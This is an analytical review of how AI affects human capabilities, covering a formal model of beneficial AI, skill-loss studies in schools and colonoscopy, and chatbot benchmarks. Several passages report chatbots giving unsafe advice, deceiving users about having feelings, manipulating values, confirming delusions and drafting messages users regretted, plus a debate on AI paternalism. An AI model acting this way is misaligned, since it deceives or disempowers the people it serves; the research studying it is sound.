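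An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the replies of 15 models, including its own, from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower for giving advice the person could follow than for understanding their situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for feasible advice. In one of the severe failures, models told a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. No model averaged more than 3.1 for the safety of its advice, and the better a model did overall, the more its score for caring tone exceeded its score for safety.

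This approach suits general-purpose models better than a list of assumptions about users does, and a company could repeat the test before each release. But the messages are all in English, and the main scores come from a single AI judge, although its judgments agreed well with those of people from the regions on a subset. The test also scores one reply to one message, whereas a good adviser who suspected that someone couldn't safely go to the police would ask before recommending anything.

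## A formal model of when AI benefits a person

An auditor who looks for conversion factors can find out why a diabetes patient can't store frozen meals, but someone first has to decide what counts as a benefit. Sales figures are a poor guide. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, the philosopher Alex John London asks how many people bought an Alexa, Amazon's voice-controlled speaker, and no longer use it.

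In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use the capability approach to build a mathematical model that separates trivial benefits from those that matter in a person's life. They point out that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit. They hope the model will give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary, and they chose mathematics because it forces authors to specify exactly what they mean. It also lets readers check the result, and in several places the formulas don't match the surrounding explanations.

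### From resources to freedom

The model describes one person at one moment. Take an older woman who likes to cook for her friends.

| Symbol | Meaning | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | A bundle of resources, chosen from the set *X* of bundles within her reach | Money, a stove, recipes |
| *c* | Her personal characteristics | Strength, memory, reading skill |
| *s* | The conditions of her society | Shops, buses, customs |
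| *f* | A pattern of use, chosen from the set *F* | Cooking for friends |
| *b* | The resulting combination of functionings | Eating well, having company |

The symbols fit together as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

In words, a person with certain characteristics, living in a certain society, uses resources in a certain way and ends up doing and being certain things. An AI system counts as a resource if she can get hold of it. Information, such as how to operate the system or where a job is available, is also a resource.

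The conversion factors are in *c* and *s*. London and Heidari put roads and libraries in *s* with social norms, so they have two groups of factors, while most capability theorists have three. At the moment of choice, the woman can decide on *x* and *f* but can't change *c* or *s*.

Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the results she could bring about:

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }.

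This is Sen's capability set, limited to combinations that matter to some plausible life plan. London and Heidari judge a person's options on two separate scales rather than measuring freedom directly by *Q*, which can grow when the person gains a trivial option, like the tenth brand of washing powder.

### What everyone is owed and what one person wants

The first scale concerns what everyone is owed. A function *r* scores each combination *b* for a person's access to basic capabilities, for which London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten. The vector θ lists the threshold for each one. The person's "real freedom" is the part of *Q* that reaches all of them:

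*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ θ }.

The sign ≥ means that every score must reach its own threshold, so a surplus of health can't make up for a lack of company. A single combination must reach all the thresholds. Sen's single parent, who could hold a job or look after the children properly but not both, may therefore have an empty *Q*\*. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a *Q*\* with at least one member.

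London and Heidari let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, but not with her society or resources. Some people have disabilities so profound that nobody could bring them up to the usual level of, for example, control over their environment, so a single threshold would always leave their *Q*\* empty. The risk is that a care home could use a lower threshold to conclude that a resident already has enough, whereas Nussbaum wants people who need more help to get more of it. London and Heidari intend the exception for cases where the usual level is impossible to reach, but their formula would also allow a threshold that falls slightly with each small loss of strength.

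The second scale, a function *v*, scores each combination by how well it serves each of the person's own goals. A writer may want long, quiet hours at a computer, while someone else works only to pay for camping and fishing, so the two would score the same options very differently. These scores reflect considered, well-informed values. London and Heidari use another function, *u*, for passing desires and everyday tastes. Following *u* is harmless when choosing a pencil to sign a form, but it can do harm when the choice is a major one.

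One combination dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The person's maximal life plans are the options that nothing else dominates:

*M*(*Q*, *v*) = { *b* in *Q* : no *b*′ in *Q* dominates *b* }.

In Sen's notation, *v* gives a single number. London and Heidari use several numbers because some people think their values can't be measured on a common scale. If one life is better for a person's career and another is better for their family, neither dominates, and *M* can contain both.

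*M* usually lies inside *Q*\*, since most life plans depend on health, company and the other basic capabilities, but it doesn't have to. A person who finds fulfilment in work may put in such long hours that they fall below a threshold. This doesn't count as a deprivation in the model if they could have lived otherwise, but if they had no alternative to those hours, their *Q*\* is empty. The two cases correspond to Sen's distinction between fasting and starving.

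Keeping the scales separate also gives some protection against adaptive preferences. A woman who has stopped expecting visitors may sincerely leave friendship out of her goals, but her score for affiliation will still be low.

For the older woman who cooks, suppose the only basic capabilities are health and affiliation, each with a threshold of 2, and her own goals are independence and friendship. All the scores are invented.

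| Way of living | Health, affiliation | Independence, friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and entertaining | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Delivered meals, alone | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |

Both ways of living are in *Q*. Only cooking is in *Q*\*, because the delivered meals leave her with too little company, however healthy they are. Cooking also dominates on her own goals, so it is the only member of *M*.

### Two conditions for a permissible interaction

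London and Heidari use "interaction" for anything another person or an AI system does that changes *X*, *c* or *s*. A prime marks a set as it stands afterwards. A permissible interaction has to meet two conditions:

1. If *Q*\* had members before the interaction, it must still have at least one: *Q*\*′ ≠ ∅.
2. For every plan *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), there must be an option *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*).

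The first condition requires that the person stay above the social minimum. The second requires that each of her best plans stay open, or that she get another option at least as good for every one of her goals.

Suppose someone installs a system that locks the woman's stove. She can now eat only delivered meals, either alone, as before, or with company. Meals with company score 3 for health, 2 for affiliation, and 2 for each of her own goals.

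The system passes the first condition because the meals with company reach both thresholds. It fails the second because neither remaining option gives her the earlier scores of 3 for independence and 3 for friendship. The lock is therefore impermissible, even though her health score rises from 2 to 3 and a clinic tracking only her health would record an improvement. Without the company, her only option would score 1 for affiliation, and the system would also fail the first condition.

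The first condition requires only one acceptable way of living. London and Heidari defend this by saying that the condition describes a minimum, and that people may reasonably give up some options in return for something else. They expect the second condition to cover many of the other losses.

Even together, the two conditions would allow a system to remove every way of living except cooking and entertaining, because the woman would keep her best plan and that plan is above the thresholds. She loses nothing she wanted as long as her values stay the same, but if she later tired of cooking, she would have no alternative.

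In other ways the second condition is too strict. London and Heidari hold that people may pursue any reasonable life plan that doesn't restrict the basic entitlements of others, but the formula contains no such limit. If a swindler's best plan is to phone older people and empty their bank accounts, a filter that blocks his calls fails the condition for him. One could fix this by including only reasonable plans in *M*.

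The formula also leaves out whether people had a claim to what they lost, and this is harder to fix. If a close friend moves to another city, the woman's dinners may never be as good again, but hardly anyone would call the move impermissible. To distinguish the friend's move from the stove lock, the model would need an account of what people owe one another.

### Weak and meaningful benefit

London and Heidari define benefit with one test, which they apply to different sets. An interaction improves a set of options if every old option has a counterpart in the new set that is at least as good, and some option in the new set is better than some option in the old one. The kind of benefit depends on which set improves and on which scale:

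- **Weak benefit:** *Q* improves according to everyday preferences, *u*.
- **Meaningful benefit through real freedom:** *Q*\* improves according to access to basic capabilities, *r*.
- **Meaningful benefit through life plans:** *M* improves according to the person's considered goals, *v*.

London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for the two meaningful kinds. An earlier formal model of robot assistance, by Newman and colleagues, required only that the human and robot work towards a goal the human sets. They object that such a goal can be trivial and that the model puts no ethical limits on the means.

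Suppose the woman buys a smart speaker. She can now ask for music while she eats a delivered meal alone, which she finds slightly more pleasant than eating in silence. This option scores the same on both scales as delivered meals without music. *Q* has grown, so the speaker is weakly beneficial, but *Q*\* and *M* still contain only cooking and entertaining. The result could be different for a woman whose hands no longer let her use a telephone, because the speaker might be her way of keeping in touch with friends.

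Suppose she gets an AI meal planner, an example London and Heidari use for people in early cognitive decline. It suggests dishes that fit her budget, checks that she has the ingredients and helps her through the recipes. The planner gives her a new option that scores 3 for health and 3 for affiliation, and 4 for independence and 3 for friendship. This option improves *Q*\* because it is healthier than cooking unaided and just as sociable. It also improves *M* because it scores higher than her old plan on independence and the same on friendship. Either improvement would make the benefit meaningful. London and Heidari think that once someone can reach every threshold, the decision should generally rest on that person's own life plans.

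Checking the examples by hand reveals problems with the test. It compares any new option with any old one, so a system that changes nothing can pass. If the woman prefers cooking to delivered meals in her everyday tastes, she already has a better and a worse option, so an app that does nothing counts as "weakly beneficial". Once she has the meal planner, *Q*\* also contains a better and a worse option, so the same app counts as improving her real freedom too. The definition for life plans avoids this mistake because it compares new options only with the best of the old ones.

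The definition for real freedom also misses the benefits that London and Heidari consider most significant, those that bring people above a threshold they couldn't reach before. If a person couldn't reach one of the thresholds, no option met all of them, so *Q*\* was empty and the formula has no old option to improve on. It therefore doesn't count the rescue of someone trapped under a collapsed building as a benefit, although finding earthquake victims is one of London and Heidari's examples. An extra clause for cases where *Q*\* gains its first member would solve the problem.

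The life-plan definition leaves out gains in choice. Suppose a system would let the woman live alone in her old village, with 5 for independence and 2 for friendship. Neither this life nor her present one dominates the other, so *M* would grow from one plan to two. London and Heidari explain that a new way of enacting a life plan counts as a benefit if it leaves the alternatives intact, but their formula requires a new option that dominates an old one, and this one doesn't. Their explanation is closer to the capability approach than the formula is, since having two good lives to choose from is the kind of freedom Sen cares about.

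Someone could fix all these problems without giving up the most useful part of the model, its distinction between trivial and meaningful benefit. The symbols also help people compare ways of helping. The woman's family could add a meal planner to her resources, pay for exercises that restore her strength, or campaign for a bus to the shops. A company that sells meal planners has a financial interest in the first option and is unlikely to suggest the bus. London and Heidari say it is always an ethical question whether to change *X*, *c*, *s* or some combination.

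London and Heidari argue that when someone relies on an AI system for tasks critical to their freedom or life plans, any use of it becomes high-stakes. A fault in the speaker might not matter much to the woman, but a fault in the meal planner could make her less independent. Under the second condition, the company couldn't withdraw the planner either, because nothing else would give her a 4. That is a lot to ask of a company that is going bankrupt, but it seems a fair warning to one that plans to attract dependent users with a free service.

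### Interfering for someone's own good

London and Heidari adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman to show that overriding a person's choice can count as assistance. A man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in talking with a friend on a subway platform that he gets on the downtown train. The friend grabs his hand and drags him off. The friend acts against what the man is doing but in line with *v*, the man's considered values.

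They consider paternalism justified if it meets four requirements:

1. The helper knows what the other person would choose if well informed and thinking clearly.
2. The other person is ignorant of a fact that would change their choice.
3. There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
4. The burden of interfering doesn't outweigh the risks of leaving them alone.

The friend on the platform meets all four. He would have violated the last one by injuring the passenger or stopping the entire train.

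Paternalism is unjustified if it fails any requirement. Suppose the woman's daughter had the stove locked because she worried about burns. Her mother knows the risk and wants to cook anyway, and they had time to discuss it. The daughter has also misjudged how much her mother values independence. In London and Heidari's own example, someone buys a monitoring system for an older relative who values privacy more than safety.

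London and Heidari warn developers not to conclude that AI systems should act paternalistically, because a system's estimate of a person's values will often be wrong. Most of the examples they accept are restrictions that people choose for themselves in advance. Before going out drinking, someone might install software that blocks messages unless the sender can solve simple maths problems. An older person might use a filter that prevents the purchase of gift cards after a suspicious call. These cases are easier to justify than the one on the platform because the software doesn't rely on a guess about its owner's values. A car that brakes for a distracted driver is more like the case of the friend who grabs a hand.

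### Coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

The model covers four other wrongs, and the locked stove can illustrate each of them:

- **Coercion:** The daughter threatens to stop visiting unless her mother accepts the lock. In general, one person restricts another's choice by force, or by threatening to make them worse off, without a right to do so.
- **Deception:** The daughter says that the stove is broken. A deceiver steers someone's choice through the information they receive, for instance by hiding an option or making it look worse than it is.
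- **Exploitation:** A meal company pays for the lock so that it can sell more meals. An exploiter brings about whatever is best for their own or a third party's material gain, regardless of the other person's life plans.
- **Domination:** Someone has so much power over the woman's information or circumstances that she does what they want, whatever her own values are.

London and Heidari treat domination as the broadest category, with unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of it and coercion and deception as common means to it. They call domination the antithesis of assistance because the dominated person serves someone else's goals.

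Their AI cases include ransomware, which coerces people into paying for access to their own files, and a job platform that could demand private information before showing people vacancies. A chatbot can deceive users into thinking it has feelings, so that they confide in it. Someone who controls what a social media platform displays could dominate its users by shaping their political views.

The woman loses the same options in all the stove cases. The sets record the loss, but London and Heidari have to use ordinary words to describe the motives and methods that distinguish the wrongs. The mathematics therefore contributes less to this part of the model than to the account of benefit.

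The two conditions don't always rule out deception either. If the daughter falsely tells her mother that her friends no longer enjoy the dinners, the mother can still cook and entertain, and her considered values haven't changed. *Q* and *M* therefore stay the same, and both conditions hold. London and Heidari can reply that their conditions are necessary for permissibility, not sufficient, but then something else has to explain why the lie is wrong.

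Exploitation is a harder case because a person may freely accept an unfair offer that leaves them better off. London and Heidari mention the poorly paid workers on whom many AI systems rely. Following Nussbaum, they argue that reaching the threshold for affiliation requires being treated as a moral equal, and conclude that an unfair offer violates their first condition. Nussbaum's view may well explain why the offer is wrong, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition tests only whether at least one acceptable life remains. A worker who had an acceptable life before the offer can usually turn it down and keep that life, so her *Q*\* isn't empty. If she had no acceptable life, her *Q*\* was already empty and the condition doesn't apply.

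### One moment, fixed values and missing numbers

London and Heidari state most of the model's limits themselves. The model covers competent adults at the time they interact with a system, and leaves out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a lifetime. They recognise that these effects matter, since a person who practises a language develops a skill that becomes part of *c*. Skills can also decline. If the woman follows the meal planner's instructions for two years and forgets how to plan a meal, she may lose the option of cooking unaided, and an assessment on the day she installed it would not have included that loss.

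The model also treats *v* as fixed, which excludes people who change their minds and systems that shape the preferences they observe. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises concerns about such systems. A fixed *v* is also hard to reconcile with London and Heidari's reason for guaranteeing everyone real freedom, which is that all people share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan.

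The model's largest gap is that it includes no method for obtaining the scores or the thresholds, and small differences in them can matter. If the threshold for health were 3 instead of 2, neither of the woman's original options would reach both thresholds, and her *Q*\* would be empty. The stove lock, which comes with the option of eating in company, would then give her the first acceptable life she has had. The lock would still fail the second condition because she can't live as she wants. London and Heidari would have to count it as both a very significant benefit and impermissible, and the model has no rule for weighing one against the other.

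They refer developers to procedures such as Jacobs's capability sensitive design for the missing information. This division of labour is sensible, but Jacobs's method produces norms and design requirements, so someone would still have to turn what stakeholders say into scores.

London and Heidari warn in a footnote that the conditions are not intended to be programmed directly as a substitute for discussion, and they expect doing so to raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. The faults in the formulas support the warning, because software that applied the definitions literally would approve an app that does nothing and could find no improvement in real freedom when an earthquake victim is rescued.

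London and Heidari suggest judging mass-market products by the common or average life plans of the target group, but caution that a product could help many people who are already privileged and neglect those who need it most. There may also be no meaningful average, because the model scores each person on their own goals, such as quiet for a writer or fishing for a camper. The model also doesn't specify whose interests should come first when a system helps one person and harms another.

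### Uses and criticisms since 2023

London and Heidari presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in December 2023 and published it in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2024. Other researchers have mostly cited the model without applying it. Ratti and Graves mention it in a footnote to their audit proposal as an attempt to formalise ethical concerns, which differs from their own goal.

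The most favourable discussion is in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick" models of value. These models limit what can count as a value, so a compulsion to keep scrolling counts for less than a wish for friendship. The paper cites London and Heidari for defining wellbeing by capabilities and functionings instead of preferences, which lets them distinguish trivial help from help with a life plan. It also describes thick models in general as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

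One of London and Heidari's objections to ordinary preference rankings also applies to their own model. A ranking shows that someone puts health first but not that she wants to stay healthy to be there for her children. The function *v* improves on this by recording which goals an option serves, but it doesn't record why she has those goals or how one supports another. A system would need this information to suggest a good alternative when she can't have what she first asked for.

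*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes definitions of an AI assistant that include a moral standard, such as promoting the user's wellbeing, from purely descriptive ones. It argues that a good definition should allow for assistants that fail at their function. London and Heidari's notion of assistance includes a moral standard, but they apply it to interactions rather than products, so they can say without contradiction that a virtual assistant failed to assist its owner.

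Nobody seems to have shown yet that the model improves a product. According to the Carnegie Mellon article, London and Heidari planned to run workshops, develop teaching material, apply the framework to ongoing AI projects and measure how well it addressed ethical issues. They don't appear to have published results.

Iranmanesh and colleagues come closest to testing the model's first step, though they are not known to have used the model. They score whether a person could follow an AI's advice, which in effect checks whether the recommended outcome is in *Q*. They can do this because they wrote the scenarios and know the facts. A developer would have to find out those facts about real users, and would still need to ask each user what they want from life.

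## Measuring whether AI expands or shrinks human capabilities

London and Heidari's model needs scores for capabilities, which nobody can observe directly. AI makes capabilities even harder to score. If the older woman cooks well with the meal planner, we can't tell from her dinners whether she could still manage without it.

To find out what the planner did for her, a researcher would need to know what she could do before she had it, what she can do with it, and what she can do after losing it. The researcher would also have to compare her with people who never had a planner, because she has grown older in the meantime. Hardly any study of AI includes all of this. Most relevant studies don't use the capability approach. They measure a skill, a chatbot's replies or the content of conversations, and readers have to work out what the results imply for capabilities.

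### Asking people what they can do

Health economists have a short questionnaire about capabilities, the ICECAP-A, which they use to judge whether treatments and social care improve people's lives. Its developers interviewed 36 people about what mattered to them and held another 18 interviews to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The result has one question on each of five capabilities:

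- feeling settled and secure
- having love, friendship and support
- being independent
- achieving and progressing
- having enjoyment and pleasure

Each question has four possible answers. For friendship, they range from "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" to being unable to have any. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the developers chose phrases such as "I can have" and "I am able to" so that people would report their opportunities rather than what they currently do.

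The five answers produce a score from 0 (no capability in any of the five areas) to 1 (full capability in all of them). The weights come from the British public through best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from a set. *Predicting health-related quality of life (EQ-5D-5 L) and capability wellbeing (ICECAP-A)* describes the scoring. Taking the list from interviews is closer to Sen's approach than to Nussbaum's. Nussbaum would also object to the single score, because it lets more enjoyment make up for less independence.

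*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested whether answers to the ICECAP-A questionnaire behave as a measure of capability should. Interviewers surveyed 418 adults in Britain in 2010. The researchers had listed 97 associations they expected, for example that people with financial worries would feel less secure, and found 67 of them. They didn't find the expected links with neighbourhood crime and deprivation. One association was clearly the reverse of what they expected, with people who had trouble getting about reporting more security.

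A survey of health or happiness would also show that poor and ill people do worse, so a more demanding test is whether the ICECAP-A measures freedom. Al-Janabi and colleagues asked people how often they could do the things in life they wanted to do. Those who answered "often" averaged 0.90 on the ICECAP-A, and the seven who answered "never" averaged 0.49. Answers to this question correlated more strongly with the ICECAP-A (0.54) than with a standard health questionnaire (0.44) or a question about happiness (0.30), but only the difference between the ICECAP-A and the happiness question was statistically significant. Two other questions about freedom gave smaller differences, none statistically significant.

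The questionnaire measures something slightly closer to freedom than its rivals do, but the researchers could compare it only with other self-reports. Someone who has learned to expect little may truthfully report that she has all the friendship she can imagine. Repeated answers are fairly stable. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* compares reliability figures of 0.86 in Denmark and 0.72 in Britain. But stable answers may still reflect adaptive preferences, which can be very stable too.

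No trial of an AI system appears to have used the ICECAP-A. Researchers have used it in a trial of a treatment for knee pain, and the protocol for *E-HEalth treatment in Long-term Dialysis (E-HELD)*, a trial of internet-based therapy for dialysis patients, includes it. An AI trial could easily add its five questions, but they are so broad that a doctor who had become worse at spotting tumours without AI would probably give the same answers as before. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might well say that he can have a lot of love, friendship and support, because the question about friendship doesn't specify that these must come from people.

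### Mathematics with and without GPT-4

Schools already measure what students can do without help, so education is a convenient place to test for lost skills. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a version called GPT Tutor that had safeguards to protect learning, and some with neither.

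Bastani and colleagues report that students did better while they had access to GPT-4. When they later had to work alone, those who had used the plain version scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. The researchers attribute this to students using the plain version as a "crutch" during practice. Students who had used the other version, GPT Tutor, largely avoided this harm.

The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of students who happen to use AI with those who don't. The experiment also shows that the tool's design matters, since both versions ran on the same model. But it covered a few sessions in one subject at one school, so it can't show how large the difference would be after years of use. These students also failed to gain a skill that their classmates gained, rather than losing one they already had.

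Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the students with AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. If that is common, a questionnaire like the ICECAP-A will miss some of the losses AI causes, because a student who wrongly believes she can solve the problems will say that she is able to achieve and progress.

### Doctors who find fewer growths

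The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after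 (22.4 per cent).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The table gives the unadjusted rates from both studies.

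| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill in either group, and no lasting gain. The apparent gain in the last row mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations. Three doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did 71 per cent of this group's examinations in the final phase, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

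The middle column makes me doubt that lost skill explains the whole Polish result. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate should have stayed at or above 28.4 per cent when the AI was on. It was 25.3 per cent, although the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. Something else may have changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and list the increase in examinations among their study's limitations. The doctors may also have paid less attention even with the AI on.

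The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as in Poland. The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed small ones. The Norwegian study ignored polyps below 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected such a loss.

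*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) did find a lasting gain for some doctors. It analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so three more years of practice could explain the improvement.

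*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that researchers should directly measure how doctors perform with and without AI instead of inferring it from the model's accuracy. One trial in the review shows why. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In Sen's terms, the doctors had an excellent resource but something prevented them from converting it into better diagnoses, and a hospital that recorded only who had access would have mistaken this for a success.

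### Testing the chatbot instead of the person

Experiments with people are slow, and companies replace their AI models every few months, so Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test how the models behave instead in *HumanAgencyBench*. They define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and chose six chatbot behaviours that they think support it. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies of 25 chatbots. The table shows the average scores, where 100 per cent would mean that every reply fully supported the user's agency.

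| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
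| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In one of the learning tests, a student asks why a measure of fit in a statistics exercise keeps falling, and wants guidance without a direct explanation. A reply loses seven points for stating the solution and four for asking no guiding questions. Most chatbots gave a detailed explanation and then the answer, despite the student's request. The plain version of GPT-4 in the Turkish school had a similar problem.

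No company's models did best at everything. Anthropic's had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. Newer models weren't always better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. All the models tested are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for showing that this kind of behaviour can get worse as models improve in other ways.

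To check the scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, compared with only 0.32 for a single person and the average of the others. The model is thus a reasonable stand-in for a group of raters, but people seem to disagree a lot about which replies support agency.

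A capability theorist would have reservations about some of the six behaviours. Someone who has thought about two job offers for a month and asks a chatbot to pick one may be exercising agency rather than giving it up, and a refusal could be the paternalism that Oosterlaken warned designers about. The test messages for value manipulation use strange values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, because ordinary moral and political values would have triggered the models' safety rules. A chatbot could therefore do well on these tests and still try to change people's religious views.

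Each test is a single exchange in English, in which a chatbot replies to one message from an invented user. The tests can show whether a chatbot offers a student the chance to learn, but not whether any student gets better at statistics. Sturgeon and colleagues accept most of these limits, call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

### What happens in real conversations

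Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team used software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers.

*Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, the paper mostly measures the potential for each of these. For example, a chatbot that confirms a delusion could distort a user's beliefs, and one that writes every message to a user's girlfriend could distort the user's actions.

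Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those on software development.

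The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or moved house because of it. In 0.018 per cent, they had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

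Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is some of the better evidence for Sen's view that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people are doing. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings could make it more popular and worse for its users. The share of rated conversations with this potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users or the users' trust in AI had changed.

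Anthropic's own models did the classifying. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level on a four-level scale, but that still allows "moderate" to be confused with "severe". The definition of empowerment is a bigger problem here. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude a person's options from it, so even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. A capability theorist would say that he has lost a great deal. If a chatbot gave a user dozens of new options and one false belief, Sharma and colleagues would count only the belief.

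### The Human Development Report 2025

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which publishes the index that Sen helped devise, made AI the theme of its 2025 annual report. Unlike the experiments and the chatbot studies, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) belongs to the capability tradition. It treats the choices people have and can realise as essential to human development, and argues that attention to what AI can do has obscured them. One chapter covers how AI can enhance or subvert human agency, and others cover AI at different stages of life and how hype about it can worsen exclusion.

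The main statistical finding of UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report is that the projected rise in the Human Development Index was the smallest since 1990, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021, and that inequality between rich and poor countries was growing, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025). This finding isn't about AI, but UNDP presents AI as a possible way to restart progress if people make the right choices about it.

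For the report, UNDP also surveyed public opinion in 21 countries that together represent 63 per cent of the world's population (UNDP, *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, 2025). Interviewers spoke to about a thousand people in each country, mostly by telephone. Euronews (2025) reported that 60 per cent of respondents expected AI to affect their employment positively.

That finding is about people's hopes. A worker in Nigeria who expects AI to create a job for her may be right, but her answer doesn't show that she has the electricity, training or employer the job would require. The index doesn't show this either. If life expectancy in a country rose after its clinics adopted AI, the index would rise too, whether or not AI was the cause. If the country's students became unable to do mathematics on their own but stayed in school for the same number of years, the index wouldn't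 reflect the loss. An organisation with UNDP's reach could add questions about what people can do with and without AI, but it would need tests as well as interviews, because the Turkish students judged their own learning so inaccurately.

### When a lost skill is a lost capability

Losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They would object only if the lost skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them.

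The example is convincing for most of us because GPS nearly always works and we have road signs if it doesn't. It is less convincing for someone sailing alone across an ocean. Whether a tool replaces a skill depends on how reliably the person will have the tool, as with the batteries in Mbire. It also depends on how much harm a failure would do, and getting lost is more dangerous at sea than on the way to a restaurant.

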